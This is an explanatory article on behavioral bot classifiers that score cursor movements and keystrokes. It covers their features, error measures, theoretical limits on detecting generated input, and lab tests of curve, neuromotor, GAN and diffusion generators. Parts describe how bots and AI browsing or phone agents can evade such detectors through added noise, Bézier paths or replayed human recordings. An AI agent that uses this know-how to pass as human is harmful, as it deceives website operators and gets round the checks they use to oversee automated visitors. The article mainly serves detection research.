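# Generated human-like input and adversarial attacks on behavioral bot classifiers

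## What behavioral bot classifiers measure, and how they can be attacked

A behavioral bot classifier scores a visitor's cursor movements and keystrokes to judge whether they came from a person or an automated program (a bot). Websites use these classifiers against comment spam, ticket scalping and logins with stolen passwords, usually together with other evidence such as the visitor's network address and browser properties. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which interrupts the visitor once with a puzzle of distorted letters or pictures, a behavioral classifier runs in the background for the whole session, meaning all the events of one visit and the pauses between them. It can therefore detect a bot that takes over after a person has solved a CAPTCHA.

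As early as 2006, Park, Pai and colleagues treated any mouse or key event as evidence of a person in *Securing Web Service by Automatic Robot Detection*. They added a script to each page that fetched an image with a random name as soon as the visitor moved the mouse, and the server marked the session as human if it received the right request. On CoDeeN, a network of open web proxies, they detected mouse movement in 22.3% of about 930,000 sessions in one week. Their "false positive rate" of at most 2.4% refers to robots that might pass as people, whereas later work usually uses the term for people mistaken for robots. They conceded that a serious attacker could write a bot that fakes the events, but knew of no such bot.

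In *Battle of Botcraft*, Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues (2009) recorded 30 people and one popular bot playing *World of Warcraft*. The bot sent mouse and key events to the ordinary game program, so the presence of events could not distinguish it from a human player. The researchers instead compared timing and movement, an approach they called "human observational proofs". Their neural network detected 99.8% of the bots in about 40 seconds on average, though all of these were one bot program in ten configurations.

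### From a form submission to a verdict

When a visitor moves the cursor to a comment form's submit button and clicks it, the browser emits a series of mousemove events, then mousedown, mouseup and click. *Mouse Events*, a draft from the web standards body W3C, sets out this sequence and the data each event carries, including the cursor's coordinates on the screen and in the browser window, and the mouse button involved. A script in the page can listen for these events and record the time of each in milliseconds.

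| Browser event | What triggers it | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| mousemove | The cursor changes position | Speed, path length, direction, straightness |
| mousedown, mouseup | The visitor presses and releases a mouse button | Length of the click, pause before it |
| keydown, keyup | The visitor presses and releases a key | Hold time, flight time, overlap, deletions |
| scroll | The page position changes | Distance and duration of each burst |

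Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2013) built a classifier for this case in *Blog or block*. Their script recorded key presses and releases, mouse movements, and mouse button presses and releases, but not scrolling. It replaced every typed character with a wildcard to protect the visitor's privacy. On Windows 7, the system read the mouse 125 times a second. The server combined the raw events into actions. The press and release of the same key became one keystroke, and a run of mousemove events with gaps of at most 0.4 seconds became one movement.

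Each action then became a row of numbers. For a movement, these included its duration, path length, displacement (the straight-line distance from start to end), average speed and efficiency. Efficiency is displacement divided by path length, so a perfectly straight movement has an efficiency of 1. If a cursor ends up 300 pixels to the right of its starting point and 400 pixels above it, the displacement is 500 pixels. If its path measured 540 pixels and took 0.9 seconds, the average speed was 600 pixels per second and the efficiency was 0.93.

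One further feature, timing entropy, described the session as a whole. It measures how hard it is to predict the next interval between events from the intervals before it:

H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Here X₁, X₂ and so on are successive intervals, sorted into bins, and H is Shannon's entropy, −Σ p log p, taken over the sequences that occur. Chu and colleagues added a correction for short samples. A program that presses a key exactly every 50 milliseconds has an entropy of zero because the next interval is fully predictable.

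The classifier was a decision tree, a branching series of feature tests that an algorithm learns from labeled examples. It labeled each group of four consecutive actions "human" or "bot", and the visitor received the label given to the majority of 24 groups. The share of groups labeled "bot" was in effect the visitor's score, with a threshold of one half. Many other classifiers output a probability, and the site chooses the threshold.

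On 207 hours of input from 1,078 members of a busy blog site and 32 hours from bots, the system caught 97.9% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the people. With only four groups, or sixteen actions, it caught 70% of the bots, so such a classifier misses more bots when visits are short. The test bots came from the same two tools as the training bots, so the result does not measure transfer, that is, how well a classifier performs against a kind of bot absent from its training data.

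Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, used 50 behavioral features to tell people from AI browsing agents (language models that operate a browser for a user). Many are the same timing and movement measures used in earlier classifiers, with scroll bursts and counts of changes to form fields added. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) again includes an entropy feature, calculated from the cursor's trajectory. It takes its human values from more than 14,000 recorded CAPTCHA sessions but draws its values for conventional bots from assumed distributions, so the gap it finds between humans and conventional bots partly reflects those assumptions.

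### Regularities in human movement and typing

The features work because human input is variable in particular ways. Fitts' law describes the best-known regularity of pointing: the time to reach a target grows with distance and shrinks with the target's width. Khan, Devlen and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics*, a survey, trace it to experiments in which people tapped plates with a stylus and moved discs and pins from place to place. Fitts defined an index of difficulty, in bits,

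I = log₂(2A / W)

where A is the distance to the target and W its width. Movement time is then roughly a + b·I, with a and b measured for a given person and device. A button 20 pixels wide at a distance of 640 pixels has an index of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. At 1,280 pixels the index is 7 bits. Doubling the distance thus adds a fixed amount of time, b, and does not double the total. Khan and colleagues cite one check of the law outside the laboratory, in which Zheng recorded people clicking text links on a web forum and found that mean action time did rise with the index.

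The 2009 game bot clearly broke this pattern. Its cursor speed rose in proportion to distance, so a long movement took as long as a short one. Gianvecchio and colleagues inferred that the bot used a few fixed timers for its movements.

Fitts' law concerns only the total time of a movement. Within a single aimed movement, the cursor speeds up to a peak and then slows down, so a plot of its speed over time is roughly bell-shaped. The last stretch is slower and less smooth because the person compares the cursor with the target and makes small corrections, which can appear as minor bumps in speed or slight turns. Sometimes the cursor overshoots and comes back. A classifier can detect this pattern from the timing of the peak, the number of secondary peaks, or the share of time the cursor spends near the target. A program that moves the cursor along a line at constant speed produces neither the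 bell-shaped curve nor the corrections.

Cruder measures were enough to detect the bots of the time. In Chu and colleagues' data, the scripted bot moved at an average of 1,521 pixels per second and people at 427. About 59% of the bot's movements had an efficiency above 0.94, compared with 29% of the human ones. But such measures are weak protection because a programmer can match the human values by slowing the cursor and bending its path. It takes more work to reproduce the relations between quantities, such as how duration varies with distance and how speed changes over the course of a movement.

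The two basic measures of typing are hold time, from the press of a key to its release, and flight time, from the release of one key to the press of the next. Suppose someone types "the", presses *t* at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 110, presses *h* at 95 and releases it at 190, and presses *e* at 240. The hold time of *t* is 110 milliseconds. The flight time from *t* to *h* is −15 milliseconds, because the typist pressed *h* before releasing *t*, and the flight time from *h* to *e* is 50. Some researchers, including Chu and colleagues, measure from press to press instead, which gives 95 and 145 for the same keys, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

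Overlaps of this kind are common in human typing. Wang and colleagues often saw two presses followed by two releases among their 56 student participants. The students' hold times and gaps between keys were also longer and more variable than those of any agent tested. Human intervals have a long tail because people stop to think. In the game recordings, human intervals followed a Pareto distribution, with many short intervals and a few very long ones, while the bot's intervals clustered at 1 second and 5.5 seconds. However, those recordings were of game commands, and people type prose with a different rhythm.

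A feature that only counts deletions can miss differences between how people and agents delete text. Two of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied, Manus and Skyvern, deleted text at rates comparable to people's, with deletions making up 7% and 2% of their keystrokes. But Manus pressed delete before it began to fill a field, and Skyvern repeatedly typed a whole entry and then removed all of it, whereas human deletions plausibly come from slips and second thoughts while writing.

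### How studies measure errors

A classifier can err by flagging a person or by missing a bot, and the threshold trades one error against the other. Suppose that five people receive bot scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five bots receive 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags one of the five people, so its false-positive rate, the share of human samples wrongly flagged as automated, is 20%. It also misses one of the five bots. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would flag none of the people but miss two bots.

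The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, here 20%. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. In the example, the bot scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

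For a website, the false-positive rate often matters most, because people usually far outnumber bots on a form worth protecting. At Chu and colleagues' rates, a site with 10,000 visitors, ten of them bots, would catch nearly all ten bots but also flag about 20 people, so about two-thirds of the flagged visitors would be human. This can happen even with a high ROC-AUC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false positives for any site to use.

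### Kinds of attack and levels of knowledge

Attackers have three broad ways to get automated input past such a classifier. The most direct is generated input, meaning cursor or keyboard events that a program produces to resemble a person's. A heuristic generator follows hand-written rules, such as drawing a curve and adding noise. A learned generator is trained on recorded human input. It can be a GAN, for instance, which pairs a neural network that produces samples with another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Both kinds of generator are designed to imitate people in general, so success against one classifier should carry over, at least partly, to others.

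Replay attacks play back recorded human input, either unchanged or adjusted to a new target, instead of generating it with a model, so the shape of the movement is human. Chu and colleagues caught a replay bot 94.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a scripted bot. They attributed the replay result to the tool, which reproduced the timing of events too regularly. The result is therefore weak evidence about faithful replay, and the tool's traces totaled just two hours. Against a better tool, they relied on the effort replay requires, since an attacker who wants to post many different messages needs a person to type each one first.

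An adversarial example is an input altered so that a particular classifier misjudges it. A trace x records the timed events of one movement or one typed text, and the classifier gives it a bot score f(x). The attacker looks for an altered trace x′ whose score f(x′) is below the detection threshold τ. The cursor must still end on the button, the text must still come out right, and the timestamps must stay in order. This definition does not require x′ to look human, so a detector's acceptance of a session as human is not evidence that the session resembles human input.

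How far these attacks can go depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the model can privately compute the score of any trace and, if the model is a neural network, work out which small changes lower the score fastest. An attacker who knows only the features can try to match their distributions in human input, or train a substitute classifier, called a surrogate, and attack that. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns from each attempt only whether the site let the session through, and a block is hard to interpret because the site may have blocked the session because of its network address.

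Outsiders seldom know which features commercial detectors use, let alone which models. Security researchers still often assume a well-informed attacker, so that a defense does not depend on secrecy. *Towards Systematic Evaluation of the Evadability*, a 2008 framework for evaluating detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), assumes that the attacker knows precise details of the detection algorithm. Results under that assumption are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of what happens on a live site.

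### An early study of evasive bots

Researchers who had worked on the game and blog detectors soon began studying attacks. In *Evasive bots masquerading as human beings on the web*, Jin, Offutt and colleagues (2013), two of whom had worked on the blog detector, asked how closely a bot could match human input statistics. They recorded 35 people using Gmail, Facebook, Twitter, Google News and Blogger, and measured the times between clicks, the times between keystrokes and the angles of mouse movements. They fitted seven standard probability distributions, such as the normal and the log-normal, to each quantity and had the bot draw its values from the one that fitted best.

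To judge the result, Jin and colleagues compared histograms of human and generated input with a modified Kullback–Leibler distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

D(H₁, H₂) = Σ ½ (H₁(i) + H₂(i)) · |log(H₁(i) / H₂(i))|

H₁(i) and H₂(i) are the shares of the two samples that fall into bin i. Identical histograms have a distance of zero. The distances between individual people and the human average served as a baseline for comparison.

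The best-fitting distribution for timing varied with the application and even with the person. By choosing it case by case, the researchers obtained timings that they judged highly similar to human ones. Movement angles were harder to imitate. People's angles were so similar to one another that a detector could set a strict threshold, and none of the seven distributions consistently stayed under it, although some came close on Facebook and Blogger. On a website that the researchers had built, the bot also passed three simple checks for the presence of expected events.

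They did not test the bot against a working behavioral classifier. They argued that it would evade any existing one because it behaved so much like a human, but their measurements don't support so strong a claim. Their distance measure compares one quantity at a time and ignores order. If fast keystrokes tend to come in runs, a bot that draws each interval independently can match the histogram of intervals exactly and still get the runs wrong, and timing entropy can detect that sort of difference. Likewise, matching the set of angles does not show that long movements take longer than short ones, as Fitts' law requires.

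Jin and colleagues expected defenders to respond with new features, and suggested basing some on the purpose of a visit. A person follows several links to read several pages, while a click-fraud bot may return to the same paid link repeatedly, even if its cursor movements look natural. The researchers also proposed comparing sessions, reasoning that evasive bots behave more consistently than people do.

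## How well generated input could be told apart in theory

Jin and colleagues compared histograms of single quantities, but comparing whole traces is stricter. Let P be the distribution of human traces and Q the distribution of traces from a generator, with p(x) and q(x) the probabilities of a trace x under each. The distance between P and Q limits how well any classifier that sees only the trace can distinguish human from generated traces, whatever its features or model.

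### The best possible classifier

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of traces A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same trace. A classifier that flags every trace in A catches a share Q(A) of the generated traces and wrongly flags a share P(A) of the human ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots it catches and the share of people it lets through, is therefore

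½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The classifier reaches this limit if it flags exactly the traces where q(x) is greater than p(x). Suppose that every movement is straight, slightly curved or strongly curved. People produce the three kinds 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, and a generator produces them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The differences are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, so TV is half their sum, 0.30. The best classifier flags only straight movements, which catches 50% of generated movements and flags 20% of human ones, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. Calculating features from a trace cannot increase the difference between P and Q, so no choice of features raises the limit.

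ROC-AUC has a similar limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives it for detectors of machine-written text, but the argument works for any kind of sample:

ROC-AUC ≤ ½ + TV − ½ TV²

An ROC-AUC above 0.9 thus requires a TV of more than about 0.55.

Nobody can write down p(x) and q(x) for real cursor movements, so researchers train a classifier and measure its accuracy. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that this gives only a lower bound on TV. A balanced accuracy of 80% on new data is evidence that TV is at least 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. A balanced accuracy of 50% gives no information about TV, because a better classifier might still separate the two distributions.

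### Jensen–Shannon divergence and GAN training

A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, connects detection to the training of generators. It compares P and Q with their average, M = ½ (P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and JS runs from 0 to log 2, about 0.693. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns it into a limit on TV. Under that inequality, TV(P, M) is at most √(½ KL(P‖M)), and the same holds for Q. Since M lies halfway between P and Q, TV(P, M) is half of TV(P, Q). Squaring both inequalities and averaging them gives ¼ TV² ≤ ½ JS, and hence

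TV ≤ √(2·JS)

In the example with three kinds of movement, JS is 0.062 nats, so TV can be at most 0.35. The true value is 0.30. This bound is useful only for small divergences, since at 0.5 nats it reaches 1, the largest value TV can take. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) gives the exact minimum of JS for each TV, which limits TV to about 0.90 at 0.5 nats. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI models more efficiently, shows that JS grows at most linearly with TV. For two distributions, this means TV is at least JS / log 2, so a large divergence guarantees that a good classifier exists.

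GANs bring in JS through their training objective. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, calls the network that judges samples the discriminator. Its output D(x) is the estimated probability that sample x is real. The discriminator maximizes the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and its score is

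−log 4 + 2·JS(P, Q)

The generator is trained to lower this score, which reaches its minimum of −log 4 only when Q equals P. Training a GAN on human traces would therefore directly reduce the quantity that limits all detectors. However, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that this account assumes an optimal discriminator, while real training uses an imperfect one.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) considers distributions that each occupy a thin part of the space of possible samples, like two curves drawn on a sheet of paper. Unless the curves coincide along some stretch, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence stays at log 2 however close together they lie, and a perfect discriminator exists. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for up to 25 passes through the data, froze the generator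 and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy quickly approached 100%, even though the generated images were very good by then.

A weak discriminator can also be too easy to fool. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish a distribution from a large enough finite sample of it. A generator that only reproduced stored human traces could therefore do well in training. For both reasons, a generator's success against its own discriminator is poor evidence that its traces are human-like, and a fair test needs a separately trained classifier.

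### Three theorems about imitating human touch

*Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that operate phone apps by tapping and swiping. It describes a game in which the platform uses a detector to distinguish human touch events from the agent's, while the agent tries to avoid detection and still complete its task. The paper's three theorems cover how well the detector can perform, but not whether the agent completes its task.

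The proofs assume that human traces have a probability density, which means that they spread through every dimension of the space of traces. They also assume that the unmodified agent's traces lie in a lower-dimensional part of that space, as perfectly straight swipes do, so the two distributions do not overlap. Zhu and colleagues also restrict the detector to Lipschitz-continuous functions, so its score can change only at a limited rate as the trace changes. The assumptions about traces are idealizations, because devices record positions and times in discrete steps, and a short human swipe can be perfectly straight at that resolution.

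**The divergence bound.** The best detector's score against an agent with distribution Q is −log 4 + 2·JS(P, Q). This is the GAN result again, and it holds when the detector can be any function. A Lipschitz-continuous detector may fall short of this score because p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) can change too abruptly, so the formula is an upper limit for the detectors that Zhu and colleagues consider. Because the score is an average of logarithms, one has to convert it through TV to learn about accuracy. For example, a JS of 0.01 nats limits balanced accuracy to about 57%. That limit applies to whatever x stands for, so if x is a single swipe, a detector that sees twenty swipes can do much better.

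**Added variance.** A program can add random variation to an agent's movement before it reaches the screen. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the variation gives every possible trace a positive probability density, JS falls below log 2. This holds because the unmodified agent's traces never overlap with people's, while the varied agent's traces do to some extent. But the theorem does not establish how far JS falls, and more variance is not always better.

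Suppose an agent's swipes are perfectly straight before it adds noise, while people's swipes deviate sideways by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. If the agent adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the best classifier of sideways deviation still has a balanced accuracy of 90%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. At 100 pixels, it returns to 90% because the agent varies far more than people do.

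The theorem also fits its intended application poorly. Zhu and colleagues cite it to support bending swipes with B-splines, smooth curves determined by a few randomly placed control points. If eight random numbers fix the whole path, a trace of 50 points, with 100 coordinates, still lies in a thin part of the space. Such curves do not give every trace a positive density, so the theorem does not apply to them. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that noise can make two thin distributions overlap if it is added to both, but that the divergence between a thin distribution and a noisy copy of itself stays at the maximum. If the mechanics of the hand confine human traces to smooth paths, independent noise on each point of a generated trace would add jitter that people do not produce. Using the theorem here therefore depends on the assumption that human traces fill the whole space.

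**Matching human recordings.** The remaining theorem concerns agents that choose a recorded human swipe and rotate and scale it to fit a new target. As the number of recordings approaches infinity, the best Lipschitz-continuous detector's score falls to −log 4, the level of guessing. The proof bounds the detector's advantage by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance between a sample and its source distribution shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Strictly, the proof also requires the detector's output to stay away from 1, where a logarithm in the score is unbounded, and Lipschitz continuity does not guarantee this.

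The proof does not establish the broader claim that Zhu and colleagues make when discussing the theorem, that matching drives JS toward zero and would therefore reduce a classifier of any architecture to guessing. A finite library puts all its probability on N particular traces, and a continuous human distribution gives each of those traces a probability of zero. JS therefore stays at log 2, its maximum, for every finite N. Only the theorem's restriction to Lipschitz-continuous detectors prevents them from exploiting this difference.

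The restriction excludes some common classifiers. Decision trees, including the one in Chu and colleagues' blog detector, change their output abruptly at each split. So does XGBoost, which combines many trees. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, XGBoost still identified matched swipes with at least 94.5% accuracy. A website could also look for repeated traces. If an agent picks at random from 1,000 recordings, a session of 40 movements contains at least one repeat about 55% of the time. A detector can undo rotation and scaling before comparing traces.

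The theorem also assumes that the sample comes from the distribution of human movements for the task at hand, which is only approximately true of adjusted recordings. If a program stretches a 300-pixel movement to 600 pixels and keeps the original timing, the speed doubles, whereas by Fitts' law a person would usually take longer. Zhu and colleagues reduce the distortion by choosing a recording of similar distance and direction, which is easier with a larger library. But the proof gives no rate of convergence, which can be slow when traces vary in many ways. With ten independent features, halving the Wasserstein distance generally takes about a thousand times as many recordings.

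### Evidence from many movements

Small differences between single human and generated movements can add up over a session. By Le Cam's lemma, the smallest possible sum of a classifier's two error rates is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and generated input. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the example of a social media account. One post may give little evidence of whether a bot wrote it, but the TV between sets of independent human and bot posts approaches 1 exponentially as the number of posts grows.

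The effect is easy to calculate if scores follow normal distributions. Suppose that a classifier's scores have the same variance for people and bots, and that the average bot score is d standard deviations higher. Then

ROC-AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports an ROC-AUC of 0.72 for a classifier trained on a learned generator's cursor movements, which corresponds to a d of about 0.82. Averaging n independent scores divides their standard deviation by √n and so raises the separation to d√n. For ten movements it is 2.6 standard deviations, and ROC-AUC is about 0.97.

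A website would choose a threshold that few people exceed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, and the share of bots detected is Φ(d√n − 2.33).

| Movements | ROC-AUC, independent | Bots detected at 1% false positives, independent | ROC-AUC, correlation 0.2 | Bots detected at 1% false positives, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
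| 1 | 0.72 | 7% | 0.72 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 61% | 0.86 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.995 | 91% | 0.88 | 26% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100% | 0.90 | 31% |

The columns for a correlation of 0.2 are probably more realistic, since one person uses the same hand and mouse throughout a visit. Someone whose first movement looks slightly robotic is likely to make more like it. If any two scores in a session have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

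[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

which approaches ρ and not zero as n grows. The separation therefore can't exceed d / √ρ. With ρ = 0.2 the maximum is 1.84 standard deviations, which gives an ROC-AUC of about 0.90. Even a thousand such movements are worth no more than five independent ones. This calculation assumes the same correlation for people and bots.

### Base rates

Because people usually far outnumber bots, judging more movements also makes a site's flags noticeably more reliable. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions come from bots. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a classifier wrongly flags 95 human sessions. If it judges single movements and detects about 7% of the bots, it finds 33 of them, and only 26% of its flags are right. With twenty independent movements, it finds about 457 bots, and 83% of its flags are right. If the movements are correlated, it can detect at most 31% of the bots, and at that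 limit 62% of its flags are right.

### Human variety, coherence and signals outside the trace

So far P has stood for people in general, but each person moves and types differently, and a website usually doesn't know a new visitor's habits. Garland worked out what such variety costs in the case of detectors for AI-written essays. If someone's writing is within a TV of δ of the AI's, a detector that catches a share β of AI-written essays must wrongly flag that person at a rate of at least β − δ. If a fraction π of people are that close to the AI, the average false-positive rate over the whole population is at least

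π (β − δ)

Garland illustrates this with invented numbers, in which 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05 of the AI. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays then wrongly flags at least 7.5% of all students. If the closest student is at a distance of 0.05, a detector that wrongly flags each student at most 1% of the time can catch at most 6% of AI essays. The same inequality applies to cursor movements, where the people closest to a bot might include those who move the pointer with assistive software. More evidence about the same person, for instance from earlier visits, can remove this limit, but a better classifier does not.

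Variety can also make a bot easier to detect. Suppose half of all people always move quickly and the other half always slowly, and a bot replays recordings chosen at random from both groups. Its single movements match the human distribution, so TV for single movements is zero. But every human session is all fast or all slow, while ten movements by the bot are all the same speed in only one of 512 sessions on average. A detector that flags mixed sessions would catch 99.8% of the bot sessions and no human ones. Real habits are less rigid, but the same reasoning applies to any trait that stays stable within a person, including the pauses between actions. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* found differences in these pauses even after the movements themselves had passed existing detectors.

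All these limits assume that the detector has only the trace. Adding other evidence can increase the TV between the human and generated distributions but cannot reduce it. Zhu and colleagues recorded phones' accelerometer and gyroscope readings but left imitating them to future work, since an agent would need system-level access to supply false ones. Websites can similarly use the visitor's network address and delivery artifacts, which are signs that software leaves in the way it sends events to the browser. Any of this evidence could still reveal a generator whose movements matched human ones exactly.

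## Laboratory tests of generated cursor movement

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups generated cursor movements and measured how well a classifier could distinguish them from recorded human movements. Each generator reproduced some properties of human movement and missed others. The accuracies reported here predate the newer learned generators that appeared in 2026, but they still show how strongly results depend on the detector's training data.

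### Straight lines and curves

The simplest generator moves the cursor from a starting point P₀ to a target P₁ along

P(t) = P₀ + s(t) · (P₁ − P₀)

where s(t), the share of the distance covered by time t, rises from 0 to 1. If it rises steadily, the speed is constant. A programmer can make it rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives a bell-shaped speed curve. But the path still has an efficiency of exactly 1, and it contains no corrections.

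Bézier curves bend the path. The common cubic form has two extra control points, C₁ and C₂:

B(u) = (1 − u)³P₀ + 3(1 − u)²u·C₁ + 3(1 − u)u²·C₂ + u³P₁

As u goes from 0 to 1, the cursor leaves P₀ in the direction of C₁ and arrives at P₁ from the direction of C₂. The formula gives the path's shape but not its timing. If a program increases u in equal steps, the cursor starts at a speed proportional to the distance between P₀ and C₁, whereas a hand starts from rest. With equal steps, the square of the speed is also a polynomial of at most fourth degree whose leading coefficient cannot be negative, so the speed has at most one peak between the ends. A person who makes a main movement and then a separate correction produces two peaks.

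Programs can avoid this by choosing the time steps separately. The timing then follows rules unrelated to the path's shape, whereas a person slows down where the path needs correcting. Splines, which join several curves end to end, allow more bends but have the same weakness, and they are also very smooth. Kovács and Antal observed in *Mouse Dynamics-based Bot Detection* that a bot's displacements between successive recorded points vary more smoothly than a person's, and included four measures of smoothness among their detector's features.

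### The neuromotor model

The sigma-lognormal model starts from the muscles and not from the path. It treats a hand movement as a sum of overlapping strokes, each of which speeds up and slows down along a lognormal curve. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, applied it to cursor movement. The speed of stroke i at time t is

|vᵢ(t)| = Dᵢ / [σᵢ √(2π) (t − t₀ᵢ)] · exp(−[ln(t − t₀ᵢ) − μᵢ]² / (2σᵢ²))

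and the velocity of the whole movement is the sum of the strokes:

v(t) = Σ vᵢ(t)

Dᵢ is the distance the stroke covers, and t₀ᵢ is its starting time. The parameters μᵢ and σᵢ set the delay and spread of the muscles' response on a logarithmic time scale. Two angles give the stroke's direction at its start and end.

A stroke covers half its distance by time t₀ + e^μ, but its speed peaks earlier, at t₀ + e^(μ − σ²). The speed therefore rises more quickly than it falls. In the human recordings, large strokes came early in the movement and small ones during the final approach to the button. When Acien and colleagues fitted the model to a straight generated movement, the strokes were wider and more symmetrical than human ones.

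The model closely fits the speed curve of a human movement that has already been recorded, but it doesn't determine how many strokes a person will need or where the corrections will fall. A generator based on it would need another rule for choosing all the parameters together. The fitting procedure also smooths the recording, which removes fine jitter. Acien and colleagues used the model only for detection. They took the maximum, minimum and mean of each of the six parameters in each half of a movement, which gives 36 features, and added the number of strokes as the 37th.

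### Generators trained on recordings

Learned generators are trained on examples instead of following such rules. A GAN for cursor movement computes x = G(z), where z is a list of random numbers and x is a list of cursor positions. The network that Acien and colleagues trained learned to accelerate at the start and make fine corrections at the end without being programmed to. However, it had no input for the target, so a program cannot specify which button the cursor should reach. Fitts' law relates the duration of a movement to the distance and width of the target, but nothing in the network's design enforces this relationship.

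An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses a trace into a few numbers, and a decoder D, which rebuilds it. In the conventional form, training minimizes the average reconstruction error:

‖x − D(E(x))‖²

In *SapiAgent*, Antal, Buza and Fejer (2021) trained autoencoders with their own algorithm. According to Kovács and Antal, the network receives a straight line and learns to turn it into a jagged, human-like path. The input therefore includes the cursor's target. This design risks averaging different human paths together. Suppose half of all people reach a button by a path that bows 20 pixels upward and half by one that bows 20 pixels downward. The single path with the smallest average squared error is a straight line, which nobody drew. A network with no random component will also produce the same path whenever it receives the same line.

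Diffusion models avoid averaging by starting from noise. During training, a program blends a human trace x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. A network learns to estimate the noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate a trace, the program begins with pure noise and removes a little at a time, and different noise leads to a different trace. What the model misses depends on its training data and on which quantities it represents. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *DMTG*, define a movement as a sequence of positions without timestamps. By contrast, a 2026 generator described in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* produces each time gap before the step that follows it.

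### BeCAPTCHA-Mouse

BeCAPTCHA-Mouse is a detector and a public collection of human and generated movements. The human movements come from an existing database of 58 people, who each clicked eight buttons in a fixed order and repeated the task 300 times over one to three months. Acien and colleagues counted everything between two clicks as one movement. They combined about 5,000 human movements with 5,000 from hand-written functions and 5,000 from their GAN.

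The function-based generators were heuristic generators that paired one of three shapes (a straight line, a parabola or a logarithmic curve) with one of three speed profiles. The speed was constant, rose throughout, or rose and then fell. For a parabola,

y = ax² + bx + c

the program fixed one coefficient and calculated the other two so that the curve passed through the start and the target. The researchers took the range of coefficients from parabolas fitted to human movements, and they matched the number of points to the human mean and spread. Even the hand-written generators thus used statistics from the same recordings that the detector would later see.

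These nine combinations and the GAN produced ten kinds of bot. For each kind, Acien and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier in which many decision trees vote) on a random 70% of the samples and tested it on the rest. Against realistic bots, classifiers that used only the neuromotor features of a single movement averaged 93% accuracy. A random forest trained on all ten kinds together, with more features, reached 98.7%.

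The six added features were basic measures of the whole movement, including displacement and efficiency, like those Chu and colleagues used in their blog detector. The table gives accuracies from forests trained on movements in all eight directions.

| Generated movement | Neuromotor features | Six basic measures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, constant speed | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
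| Straight line, speed rises then falls | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Parabola, constant speed | 96.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Parabola, speed rises then falls | 94.7% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Logarithmic curve, speed rises then falls | 94.7% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| GAN | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A more human speed profile helped generated movements evade the neuromotor detector only when the path was also curved. On a parabola, it lowered the detector's accuracy by about two points, roughly the same effect as bending the path at constant speed. On a straight line, it made no real difference. The combined results support a weaker claim than that of Acien and colleagues, who considered the speed profile the most important factor because movements that sped up and then slowed down fooled the classifier up to 17% of the time.

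The results also give little reason to replace simpler features with neuromotor ones. In the figures published by Acien and colleagues, the six basic measures did better than the neuromotor features against nine of the ten kinds of bot, although they wrote that this was true only for straight lines. The neuromotor features were useful mainly when added to the basic measures. Against the parabola at constant speed, for example, adding them cut the error from 4.7% to 2.0%.

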